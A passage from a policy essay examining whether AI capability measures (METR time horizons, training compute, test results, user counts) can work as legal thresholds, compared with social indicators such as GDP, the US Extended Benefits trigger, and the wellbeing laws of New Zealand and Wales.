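The larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. None was longer than 30 hours. To find where a model's success drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but by February METR (2026) described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it gave three versions of its measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

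METR responded again on 20 November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

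Longer tasks allow METR to measure longer time horizons, but timing people on them is hard. One timed attempt at a 100-hour task would occupy a professional for two and a half working weeks, and the attempt might fail. METR will probably have to rely increasingly on estimated lengths, which its March post found to be rough, with about 80% falling within a factor of four of the true length.

Evidence from real work suggests much shorter horizons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), coding agents inside the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of about two hours, while METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a model from the spring. The technology writer Ramez Naam,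 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do on messy research tasks, and that the gap is widening. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI estimated both the hours and the success rates itself. Still, it supports METR's own caution that clean, automatically graded tasks make models look more capable than they are. Both of OpenAI's success rates also at least doubled in seven months, so they don't show that progress has stalled.

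### Where governments use it

Governments have used time horizons mainly to describe progress. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, says that AI coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Half an hour is close to METR's 80% horizons of late 2025. The 50% figure would have been about five hours, so by describing what agents could do reliably, the report gave ministers a figure roughly ten times smaller.

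The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured time horizons in its own testing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. The institute also wrote Inspect, the software METR now uses to run its tests.

These uses are conceptual and create no duties. The EU's AI Act, the state laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the federal FRONTIER Act have the most political backing, and none of them contains a threshold in hours. A less prominent bill may contain one.

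Two of those laws leave room for time horizons. When the European Commission considers designating a model below 10^25 operations, the Act's annex lets it weigh tests of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy. An official could cite a time horizon as evidence, though no particular number of hours would settle the case. SB 53 requires large developers to state the capability thresholds they use in assessing catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the measure. If a company chose a time horizon, the state would then be enforcing a commitment stated in hours, even though the legislature had never set one.

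### Why hours persuade but rarely decide

A day's work is easier for most people to grasp than 10^26 operations. A reader who has never heard of a single benchmark can see from METR's chart that models have gone from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours. Naam criticizes the chart but still calls it one of the clearest ways of showing that AI was growing exponentially. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that it spread because it lent "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative", despite contrived tasks and a very small, biased sample of people. METR's own staff also worry about the chart's reach, and the journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

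But a time horizon can be hard to use in a rule, even though it is easy to read. Suppose a rule covered any model with a 50% horizon above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, at 11 hours 59 minutes, would be covered. However, METR has made about 15% of its tasks public, and a careful regulator might exclude those in case a model had trained on them, though Anthropic told METR that it had not. Without the public tasks, the horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes and the rule would no longer cover the model. Better performance can also lower the horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, because a model that never fails easy tasks gets a steeper curve. A company could use this result to challenge the rule in court.

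The trend is much more reliable than any one model's horizon. If METR's tasks are too easy, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time barely changes. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any particular model's horizon. On 29 November a pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and reached the same view. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The blogger could not test for the bias that would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, as it may have done.

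This largely explains how governments have used time horizons. The trend is enough to argue that AI is advancing quickly, but a threshold requires the time horizon of a specific model on a specific date, which is less reliable than the trend. A measure of human influence could easily have the same problem, with most experts accepting the trend but no agreement on what value should trigger action.

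Lawmakers also like to set thresholds above what current models reach, as Biden's order did. Computing operations can be counted at any scale, so a threshold of 10^27 is no harder to define than one of 10^25. A time-horizon threshold of 40 hours, or one working week, would have exceeded the longest task METR had in March 2026, so someone would have had to write longer tasks and find people to do them before anyone could tell whether a model had crossed it.

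Lawmakers could still impose a legal duty that doesn't depend on a threshold. In its November update, OpenAI argues that AI laboratories should have to track and publicly report indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's indicators include success rates grouped by how many hours the tasks take humans. Under such a rule, each company would publish its results over time, and officials could monitor how fast they change, which is the part of the measurement that METR and its critics mostly trust.

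## Which social indicators came to drive decisions and which did not

Governments have had much longer to experiment with social statistics than with measures of AI, and a few social statistics directly determine decisions. In the United States, a rise in one measure of unemployment can extend people's benefits by 13 weeks without a vote. Other indicators had decades of research or even a statute behind them, but it is hard to name a decision that any of them changed.

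### GDP and the people who asked for it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use, usually over a quarter or a year. It developed from an earlier measure, national income, which began with a request from US Senator Robert La Follette. By 1932 the United States was three years into the Great Depression and, according to College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part 2*, nobody knew how far the economy had fallen. La Follette thought more federal spending was the way out, but deciding where to spend it required more information than anyone was collecting. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020), which now produces the figures, traces his initiative partly to the First World War, when a lack of data had made economic planning difficult.

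The Senate passed a resolution telling the Commerce Department to estimate national income. Simon Kuznets, an economist on loan from a private research bureau, took charge in January 1933 and delivered the results a year later. His team found that income, adjusted for prices, had fallen 30% between 1929 and 1932. Kuznets also warned about the measure's limits in an introduction that the think tank PRIME recommends to anyone who wants an alternative to GDP.

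The department began publishing national income regularly in 1935, but at the start of 1942 war planners needed to know whether the economy could produce the armaments the government wanted. The department therefore switched to gross national product, which showed how much of the country's output consumers, businesses and government were each buying. Kuznets disagreed with the department's economists about how much government spending belonged in the total, but the department went ahead with its own version. Like the Army Corps of Engineers' benefit-cost ratios, the measure was used while experts still disagreed about it.

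Britain did something similar. The economists James Meade and Richard Stone prepared accounts that the Treasury published with the 1941 budget, and John Maynard Keynes used such figures to work out how much the government had to raise in taxes and savings to pay for the war without runaway inflation. Stone then led the work to make countries' figures comparable. The United Nations published the first System of National Accounts in 1953 and adopted the latest revision in 2025. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) argues that the system reflects the post-war years, when people thought mainly about material growth.

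Later additions to the American accounts also followed the needs of policymakers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP Timeline 75th Anniversary* (2021) links tables of what industries buy from one another to the government's interest in stimulating growth, and better price measures to faster inflation.

GDP acquired fixed legal consequences only later, often as the baseline for another measure. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set a reference value of 3% of GDP for government deficits, and a member state that exceeds it can face a formal procedure. The EU also classes regions with GDP per head below 75% of the EU average as less developed, which entitles them to the most generous regional funding.

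### The Extended Benefits trigger

Unemployment statistics had a worse start because the 1930 US census sorted people into seven employment categories without first defining unemployment. Cobb and Rixford (1998), in *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, recount that some categories mixed people with and without work, so the results could not serve as the benchmark officials had hoped for. The government developed a standard measure during the Depression.

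Extended Benefits, a programme that Congress created in 1970, relies on a narrower statistic. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular unemployment benefits divided by the number of workers whose jobs the insurance covers. A state must begin paying extended benefits when the rate meets two conditions:

- averaged over the latest 13 weeks, it is at least 5%
- it is at least 120% of the average rate for the same 13 weeks of the previous two years

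The U.S. Department of Labor (2019) provides a worksheet for the calculation. The figures below are invented and describe a state where unemployment jumps and then stays constant.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of claimants | 104,000 | 104,000 |
| Covered workers | 2 million | 2 million |
| Insured unemployment rate | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Rates in the two previous years | 4.4% and 4.0% | 5.2% and 4.4% |
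| Average of those rates | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Current rate as a share of that average | 124% | 108% |
| Extended benefits | On | Off |

When the trigger is on, people who have used up their regular benefits, usually after 26 weeks, can claim up to 13 more weeks. The federal government normally pays half the cost. States have a strong reason to run such a programme, because their employers' federal tax credit depends on it.

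The second column shows the trigger's best-known defect. As NELP's *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015) explains, unemployment has to keep rising for benefits to continue. States can reduce this problem by adopting an optional trigger at 6% with no comparison to earlier years, and all but 12 had done so. They may also adopt a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which includes jobless people who receive no benefits. This trigger requires a three-month rate of at least 6.5% that is at least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years. People's Policy Project's *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers* (2021) urged states to adopt this trigger.

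Arizona shows how much the choice between the insured and total unemployment rates matters. Its extended benefits ended on 12 December 2020. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-49* (2020), which took effect on 20 December, lists the state's insured rate as 4.16%, more than five times its level in earlier years but below the 5% threshold. Arizona's total unemployment rate was still 7.4%, high enough to meet the optional test, but that test was evidently not in force there.

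The insured rate also leaves out people who have exhausted their regular benefits, so it can fall because many people have been out of work for a long time. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* describes what happened in the pandemic. Extended benefits began in Minnesota on 3 May 2020, and in all but one of the other states that year. They then ended early in 33 states while long-term unemployment was still high. When a measure has a fixed consequence, errors in the measure lead directly to errors in policy. Congress has never relied on the trigger alone, and it added temporary programmes in the recessions of 2008 and 2020.

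### An owner, a user and a consequence

GDP and the insured unemployment rate have little in common technically. GDP is an elaborate estimate that statisticians revise for years, while the insured rate is a simple ratio calculated from records that states already keep to pay benefits.

These indicators do share an institutional position. An agency is responsible for each one and must keep publishing it on schedule. Each also had users who were waiting to make a decision, such as senators planning relief spending, officials planning arms production, or a state agency deciding whether to keep paying claimants. The law now also attaches a fixed consequence to certain values of each.

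Governments seem to attach fixed consequences to an indicator as the last step in adopting it. Officials had used national accounts for decades before the EU wrote the 3% deficit limit, and the US government had measured unemployment for more than 30 years before Congress created Extended Benefits. Training compute became a legal trigger much faster, perhaps because the first American rule required only reports, so errors in the measure would do less harm.

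This comparison starts from two indicators that succeeded, so it cannot show that having an owner, a user and a consequence is enough for an indicator to drive decisions. GDP also gained its first users because of a depression and a world war, conditions that people designing an indicator cannot create.

### The social indicators movement

In the 1960s American social scientists set out to repeat the economists' success. Noll (2004) links the rise of the social indicators movement to prosperity, which led people in some of the richest Western countries to doubt for the first time that growth should be society's main goal. Cobb and Rixford date the movement's American launch to 1966, when Raymond Bauer published *Social Indicators*. The book came out of a project for NASA, which wanted to know how the space programme indirectly affected American society. Bauer and his main co-authors, Albert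 Biderman and Bertram Gross, called for more statistics, a social report and a system of social accounts that could guide policy.

Between 1967 and 1973, Senator Walter Mondale and others introduced bills to create a Council of Social Advisers. It would be modelled on the president's Council of Economic Advisers and would publish a social report every year. In January 1969, on the last day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, the federal health and welfare department issued *Toward a Social Report*, which also called for an annual report, but Congress never created the council.

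Some of the resistance came from inside the movement. Eleanor Bernert Sheldon, president of the Social Science Research Council from 1972 to 1979, thought it was too early to apply social indicators to policy. In her view, social goals were vaguer than economic ones, researchers understood social problems less well, and they needed better data before they could build a theory. The council founded a centre for social indicators but argued against even an annual report.

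The federal government published three large volumes of social indicators, the last in 1981. Political pressure within the Nixon administration turned them into neutral chartbooks, with hundreds of charts and almost no interpretation. No fourth volume followed. Innes (1989) recalls in *Disappointments and Legacies of Social Indicators* that by then the research council had closed its centre and many observers had judged the movement a failure. The movement still left some lasting surveys, including one of crime victims and one of housing, and several European governments went on to publish regular social reports.

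In *Knowledge and Public Policy*, Innes explains the success of some indicators mainly through institutions. She traces the history of unemployment rates, crime rates and standard budgets, which estimate what a family must spend for a given standard of living. On her account, influential indicators combine sound theory with concepts the public already understands. People with different interests help to develop and oversee them, and a deliberate process forces policymakers to consider them. She also sees formal decisions as only a small part of what leads to public action. If she is right, counting only legal triggers underestimates the influence of the social indicators movement.

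Cobb and Rixford put more weight on the movement's habit of describing conditions without explaining them. A chart of rising poverty shows a problem but gives an official no reason to prefer one remedy over another. They also think a long list of indicators weakens a project. Oregon's official benchmarks grew from 158 to 272 before the state cut them to 92. Their other explanations for the movement's decline include economic anxiety, growing distrust of government and the lack of a common unit, like money, for adding up indicators.

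The argument about causes fits GDP better than it fits Extended Benefits. Keynesian economics gave officials a reason to spend when output fell. The insured unemployment rate can trigger Extended Benefits without a theory of why people are out of work, because Congress chose the response in advance. A theory matters most when the people reading an indicator still have to decide what to do.

Cobb and Rixford's last lesson, that indicators are more likely to matter when their makers control resources, fits both. Their example is Santa Monica in California, where an indicator showed that only 15% of the city's vehicles ran on reduced-emissions fuels. The city adopted a plan to reach 75% by 2000. It could do so without persuading anyone else because it both produced the indicator and owned the vehicles.

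### What BRAINPOoL found

Interest in broader measures of progress returned in the 2000s, and a commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz gave it prominence in 2009. BRAINPOoL, an EU-funded project that ran from October 2011 to March 2014, investigated why so few policymakers used these measures. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the researchers first studied the producers of new indicators, then studied their potential users, then brought both together in case studies, and finally held workshops to plan what to do next.

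*Report on results, action research* (Seaford, 2013) covers seven case studies. Four involved organisations already well advanced in using or discussing a set of indicators: the OECD, the Welsh Government, and the cities of Rotterdam and Chrudim (Czech Republic). The other three were at an earlier stage and concerned Germany's National Welfare Index, the French region of Midi-Pyrénées and a planned state-owned British Business Bank. In most cases the researchers read documents, interviewed staff and others, held a seminar and then discussed their recommendations with the people concerned. They identified 12 barriers in five groups.

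| Group | Barriers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Tight budgets; missing or late data | Germany's index lagged by 18 months to two years |
| Resistance | Habit and aversion to risk; a belief that new measures are redundant | Some OECD staff who favoured wellbeing as a goal still treated GDP as the thing to maximise |
| Communication | Ignorance or confusion; no story that engages the public; awkward political associations | Some people in Germany associated the index with the Green Party |
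| Complexity | No single rival to GDP; difficult and uncertain analysis | OECD staff doubted that analysts could model a policy's effect on every aspect of wellbeing |
| Organisation | Nobody promoting the indicator inside government; poor cooperation between departments; too little expertise | One Welsh official called the indicators "totally disconnected from the work that goes on" |

Seaford treats the shortage of resources as a symptom, since governments find money for things they consider important. He reports that the project found no indicator that guided policy as a central measure of society's progress. That is a demanding standard, and he does list smaller effects. Britain's sustainable development indicators led to a greater focus on farmland birds, and an indicator called SPIRAL led to projects for homeless people in Belgium. Somebody is usually responsible for dealing with problems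 this narrow.

The timing of political interest also resembled that of the 1970s. CORDIS notes that people worry about the side effects of growth when growth is high and about restoring growth when it is low. An international survey found that public support in Germany for going beyond GDP fell markedly between 2010 and 2013.

The project had no full success to compare with its seven cases, so its list of barriers cannot show which ones matter most or whether removing them would lead to use. GDP succeeded despite some of the same barriers, including disputes over method. The researchers also wanted the new indicators to succeed, and part of their job was to promote the indicators' use.

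Chrudim came closest to using indicators routinely. The town adopted a set of sustainability indicators to seek the top grade, Category A, in a national scheme for local authorities. In June 2013 it was the only Czech town trying for that grade, and the three other towns that had tested the indicators did not apply that year. Chrudim's officials said objective information helped them run the town. But they were also applying for a grade, which gave the indicators something like a fixed consequence, though a voluntary one.

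### New Zealand's wellbeing law and its repeal

New Zealand went further by putting wellbeing into its public finance law. In 2019 its Labour-led government presented a "Wellbeing Budget", which drew on a Treasury framework of living standards. The best-known item was NZ$1.9 billion for mental health. But a government inquiry had called for a large expansion of mental health services the year before, so it is hard to credit the indicators with the decision.

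In 2020, Parliament changed the law to require governments to state the wellbeing objectives that would guide their budgets, and to require the Treasury to report on wellbeing at least every four years. Each government could choose its own objectives, and the law did not require anyone to act, whatever value an indicator took.

A government led by New Zealand's National Party took office in 2023. Pundit's *Why Wellbeing?* recounts how the new finance minister, Nicola Willis, complied with the legal requirement to set wellbeing objectives. Her first budget policy statement mentioned the requirement in a footnote. Her 2025 statement apparently satisfied the law by declaring three ordinary goals to be the wellbeing objectives: a more productive economy, better public services and sounder government finances.

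New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* (2026) has since removed the legal duty by repealing the sections on wellbeing objectives and the Treasury's report. It received assent on 2 April and came into force on 1 July. The Treasury had not wanted to keep the report. New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement Public Finance Act Amendment Bill Strengthening Fiscal Responsibility* (2025) argued that the report dealt with matters beyond the Treasury's fiscal role and duplicated work elsewhere in government. Inside Government (2026) quotes Willis as saying that the Treasury should concentrate on economic and fiscal advice and "not hazy feel-good ideas".

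The same Act still requires governments to state objectives for spending, revenue, the balance between them, debt and net worth. The Act sets no fixed limit for any of these either. They differ because a finance minister has to make decisions about all five every year, whatever the reporting requirements.

Sudden and Campbell (2025), in *Public Finance Amendment Bill*, a submission for the New Zealand Council of Christian Social Services, opposed the repeal and asked Parliament to keep the reporting duties. But nobody lost a payment when the duties ended. If a legislature abolished Extended Benefits, recipients would lose up to 13 weeks of income, and they would notice. That probably protects the unemployment trigger more than any of its statistical properties.

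### Wales's future generations law

BRAINPOoL's researchers interviewed Welsh Government staff and found that the official sustainable development indicators came from an earlier initiative and did not reflect the government's priorities at the time. The set included economic growth, so one official could relabel his work on growth as the pursuit of sustainable development. Another thought that judging policy by the indicators would produce "big distortions". Seaford hoped that a bill planned for 2014 would give the indicators a clearer role.

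That bill became the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. It sets seven goals and requires public bodies to choose objectives that contribute to them. Ministers must publish national indicators and report on progress every year. An independent commissioner can review public bodies' work and make recommendations, and a body that declines to follow them must publicly explain why. The Act therefore made ministers responsible for the indicators and gave many officials a reason to read them, but it attaches no consequence to an indicator reaching a particular value.

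The Act's best-known test was a proposed relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, although a planning inspector had recommended it. The commissioner had campaigned against the road and cited the Act. Drakeford gave the cost and the damage to the environment as his reasons. The Act may well have strengthened the case against the road, which would be a conceptual or political influence, but no indicator had reached a level that obliged him to reject it.

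Wales's law has outlasted New Zealand's, but Labour led the Welsh Government throughout the Act's first decade, so no incoming party had the chance during that time to do what Willis did.

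## Whether the value can be known before release

Welsh ministers learn the values of their indicators only after the period they cover has ended. But an AI developer can work out training compute before training starts, because it chooses the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of chips.

### Calculating compute twice

One method needs only the model's design. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers use an approximation:

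training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations

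This is just below the EU threshold of 10^25. Training on 20 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The total reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so the developer's choice of how much text to use also determines whether the law will presume that its model poses systemic risk.

The other method starts from the hardware. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so engineers multiply their top speed by a utilisation rate, the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Take 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, 40% utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

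10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

This cluster would pass 10^25 on its 29th day and would need about 289 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26. It could train the 20-trillion-token model in about 35 days, so a developer that has booked the cluster for 90 days must be planning something larger.

Neither estimate is exact. Utilisation of 30% would lower the hardware total to 2.3 × 10^25 and 50% would raise it to 3.9 × 10^25, but both figures are still between the European and American thresholds. Precision matters only near a threshold. The 15-trillion-token model is just below the EU threshold, and the EU counts fine-tuning towards the total. Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of the main training run, which would leave the model below 10^25. They also knew of a case of about 14%, which would take it to 1.03 × 10^25. Developers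 have since put much more compute into the later stages of training, so that part of the total has probably become harder to predict.

The EU's duty to notify relies on advance knowledge. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider has two weeks to notify from when its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, developers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold because they plan training carefully and reserve computing power in advance.

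Suppose a developer approves the 90-day run on 1 March and starts it on 1 June. If approval counts as knowing that the run will pass 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission by 15 March, eleven weeks before training starts. If the two weeks began only when the run passed 10^25, on 29 June, the developer would have until 13 July.

### From planned compute to harm

The other measures that a rule could use become available later, some of them much later.

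| Measure | When the developer can first know it | What a rule can still require |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | When it approves the training run | Notice, protection of the weights, precautions during training |
| Cost of the run at market prices | At the same time, since it is compute multiplied by a price | The same |
| Test results | Once there is a trained or partly trained model | Government access, safeguards, a delay to release |
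| Number of users | Months after release | Audits, regular reports, changes to a service already in use |
| Harm | After it has happened | Incident reports, compensation, withdrawal |

A developer can know a model's cost this early only if the rule calculates it as SB 1047 did, because a company doesn't learn what it actually spent until it closes its books. The FRONTIER Act avoids this delay by counting spending over the previous 36 months, so a developer can know its tier before it plans its next model. A measure of past activity can therefore give early notice, as long as the rule applies it to something that hasn't happened yet.

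### Whether a duty can bind before anyone knows it applies

Lawyers generally object to rules that people discover apply to them only when it is too late to comply. For example, a law might require developers of dangerous models to protect the weights during training, but define "dangerous" by a test of the finished model. A developer could then learn in October that it had broken the law by not tightening its security in June, when it could not yet have known that the law applied.

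*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, lists among the advantages of compute that it can be estimated before training. Heim and Koessler require that any metric used as a first filter be measurable early. They think this currently rules out capability tests and, before release, user numbers.

A developer can't avoid the problem by predicting test results from compute. The law journal article gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such leaps appear only because the tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. The article argues in response that often only a correct answer is useful. Even if the sceptics are right about the cause, a developer still can't forecast a model's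 score the way it can forecast the model's compute.

But the objection applies only to some duties. SB 53's 15-day limit for reporting a critical safety incident depends on harm, the last value in the table to become known. This is fair because the developer doesn't have to do anything about the report until the incident happens. Courts also hold people liable for harm that they should have foreseen, whether or not they did. The law journal article suggests that judges could treat a model's high training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable, so a number known early could matter in court even without a threshold.

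A legislature could also require developers to test every model to find out which are dangerous. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, argues that this would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that plainly pose no danger, and that startups could not afford them. Lawmakers therefore need a criterion for which models are worth testing, and it has to be available before the tests.

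### Two American attempts to rely on test results

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities rather than compute. It gave agencies 60 days to develop the benchmark and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies. A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

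A developer subject to a compute threshold knows the limit and has to estimate one number, while a developer under this order starts out knowing neither its model's score nor the limit. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn how their own models score, but points out that smaller AI companies, academics and journalists can't find out what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

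The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) discussed it in *The Many Open Questions*. OpenAI nevertheless submitted its Astra model for review, and Altman called the process "productive".

Developers may have accepted this arrangement because it is voluntary, or because the review happens before release and needn't delay it. An abandoned draft helps separate the two explanations. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House called off the signing of a nearly identical order in late May, after an overnight campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks.

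The May draft was also voluntary, but it allowed up to 90 days of review, about as long as METR's January estimate of how long horizons take to double. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes Sacks calling the cut to 30 days "a game changer", because companies could fit the review in with their other preparations and release on time. Making the review voluntary had evidently not been enough for him. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that Sacks objected more to waiting for a value than to learning it late.

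A month is enough time for extensive testing. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and asked OpenAI's models to break into it, with the models' safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, in a median time of 42.6 hours, and that GPT-6.2 Astra also always succeeded, in a median of 15.4 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even at 42.6 hours per run, a tester could repeat the exercise more than a dozen times in 30 days.

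The institute published these results on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, though it may have run the tests earlier. It noted that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve a model's performance. A test result is therefore a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and later testers may get a higher result from the same model.

The order's voluntary status is also open to doubt. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), five Democratic senators wrote that the directive took effect at once and that Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide within hours because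 it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

Although the Commerce Department was using a separate power and the agencies had not yet finished their framework, the episode is a useful test of the legal argument. Anthropic did not learn the reason for the controls before it learned of the controls themselves, and officials at first described that reason only as a national security concern. The controls still bound the company and led to a worldwide shutdown. The senators, who did not oppose restrictions as such, wanted public standards, notice and a way to appeal, all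 of which would let a developer know its position earlier.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models, including their weights, at least 21 days before release. Developers that failed to do so would face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests.

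Under this definition, a developer has to judge what other people could turn its model into. It might have to do so before any official test existed. The board has up to 120 days after enactment to hold its first meeting, but the bill sets no later starting date for the duty to give access. The attorney general would, however, have to warn a developer before taking action and give it seven days to comply. A developer that had guessed wrong could then avoid the fine, but only by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access.

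The law firm King & Spalding's analysis *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill would not make release wait for the NSA to finish its tests and does not specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. Because the bill requires no approval, a late result could embarrass a developer but could not by itself stop a release. The firm thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended, so the bill is not evidence that Congress would accept a compulsory duty based on test results.

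Access before release solves most of the timing problem for rules about release, because the result can be known before the public gets the model. It can't help with rules about training. Making compliance voluntary solves a different problem, because a company that misjudges its own model then breaks no law.

### Counting users

User numbers become available later still. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, published a report that proposes using user numbers to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises the proposal, in which lead authors Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. Providers would report their user numbers every month, and the EU's AI Office would add them up. Companies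 with a few thousand users would not have to report, while a model with millions could face extra oversight.

The AI Act already allows for this. The annex that guides the Commission's designations mentions the number of registered users and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

A metric's value has to be available before the harm occurs, which may or may not mean before release. The number of users can only be measured after release, but that is early enough for the harms that Röttger, Hovy and their colleagues have in mind. A mildly biased chatbot does little damage with a hundred users but could shift public opinion with a hundred million, even if it is far from the most capable model available. Because the danger grows with the number of users, a regulator that tracks this number can still act in time.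 For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the first few users may be enough to cause harm, so a user count would come too late.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a user threshold for online platforms and search engines. Those that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and pay for yearly audits. Platforms publish their user numbers at least every six months. The Commission then designates those above the threshold, and the extra duties start four months later. The first counts were due by 17 February 2023, the Commission made its first designations on 25 April, and the duties applied from late August.

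Several companies have disputed the count. Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own goods alongside those of other merchants, and only the other merchants' sales make it a platform under the Act. The Commission counted all of its more than 83 million users. Zalando argued for about 30 million, based on the other merchants' share of sales. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission, because Zalando could not tell which of its users had seen the other merchants' offers. Pornhub's owner reported 33 million users in 2023, and the Commission designated the site anyway.

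None of these companies could say that the duties had caught it by surprise, since the duties concern how a platform behaves from then on. But user numbers can change a lot in six months. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, and 120.4 million in the following six months, more than twice the threshold.

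### Lags, revisions and forecasts in social statistics

Most social indicators resemble user counts more than compute, because a statistical office can only measure something after it has happened, and measuring it takes time.

| Statistic | Usual wait for the first figure |
|---|---|
| New US claims for unemployment benefits | 5 days after the end of the week |
| US unemployment rate | About a week after the end of the month |
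| US GDP | About four weeks after the end of the quarter |
| US poverty rate | Until September of the following year |
| Germany's National Welfare Index | 18 months to two years |

The first figure may also be wrong. On 30 January 2009 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. Four weeks later it revised the estimate to 6.2%, and it now puts the fall at about 8.5%. President Barack Obama signed his economic stimulus on 17 February, before the first revision, so Congress had decided on its size when the official estimate of the contraction was less than half the current one.

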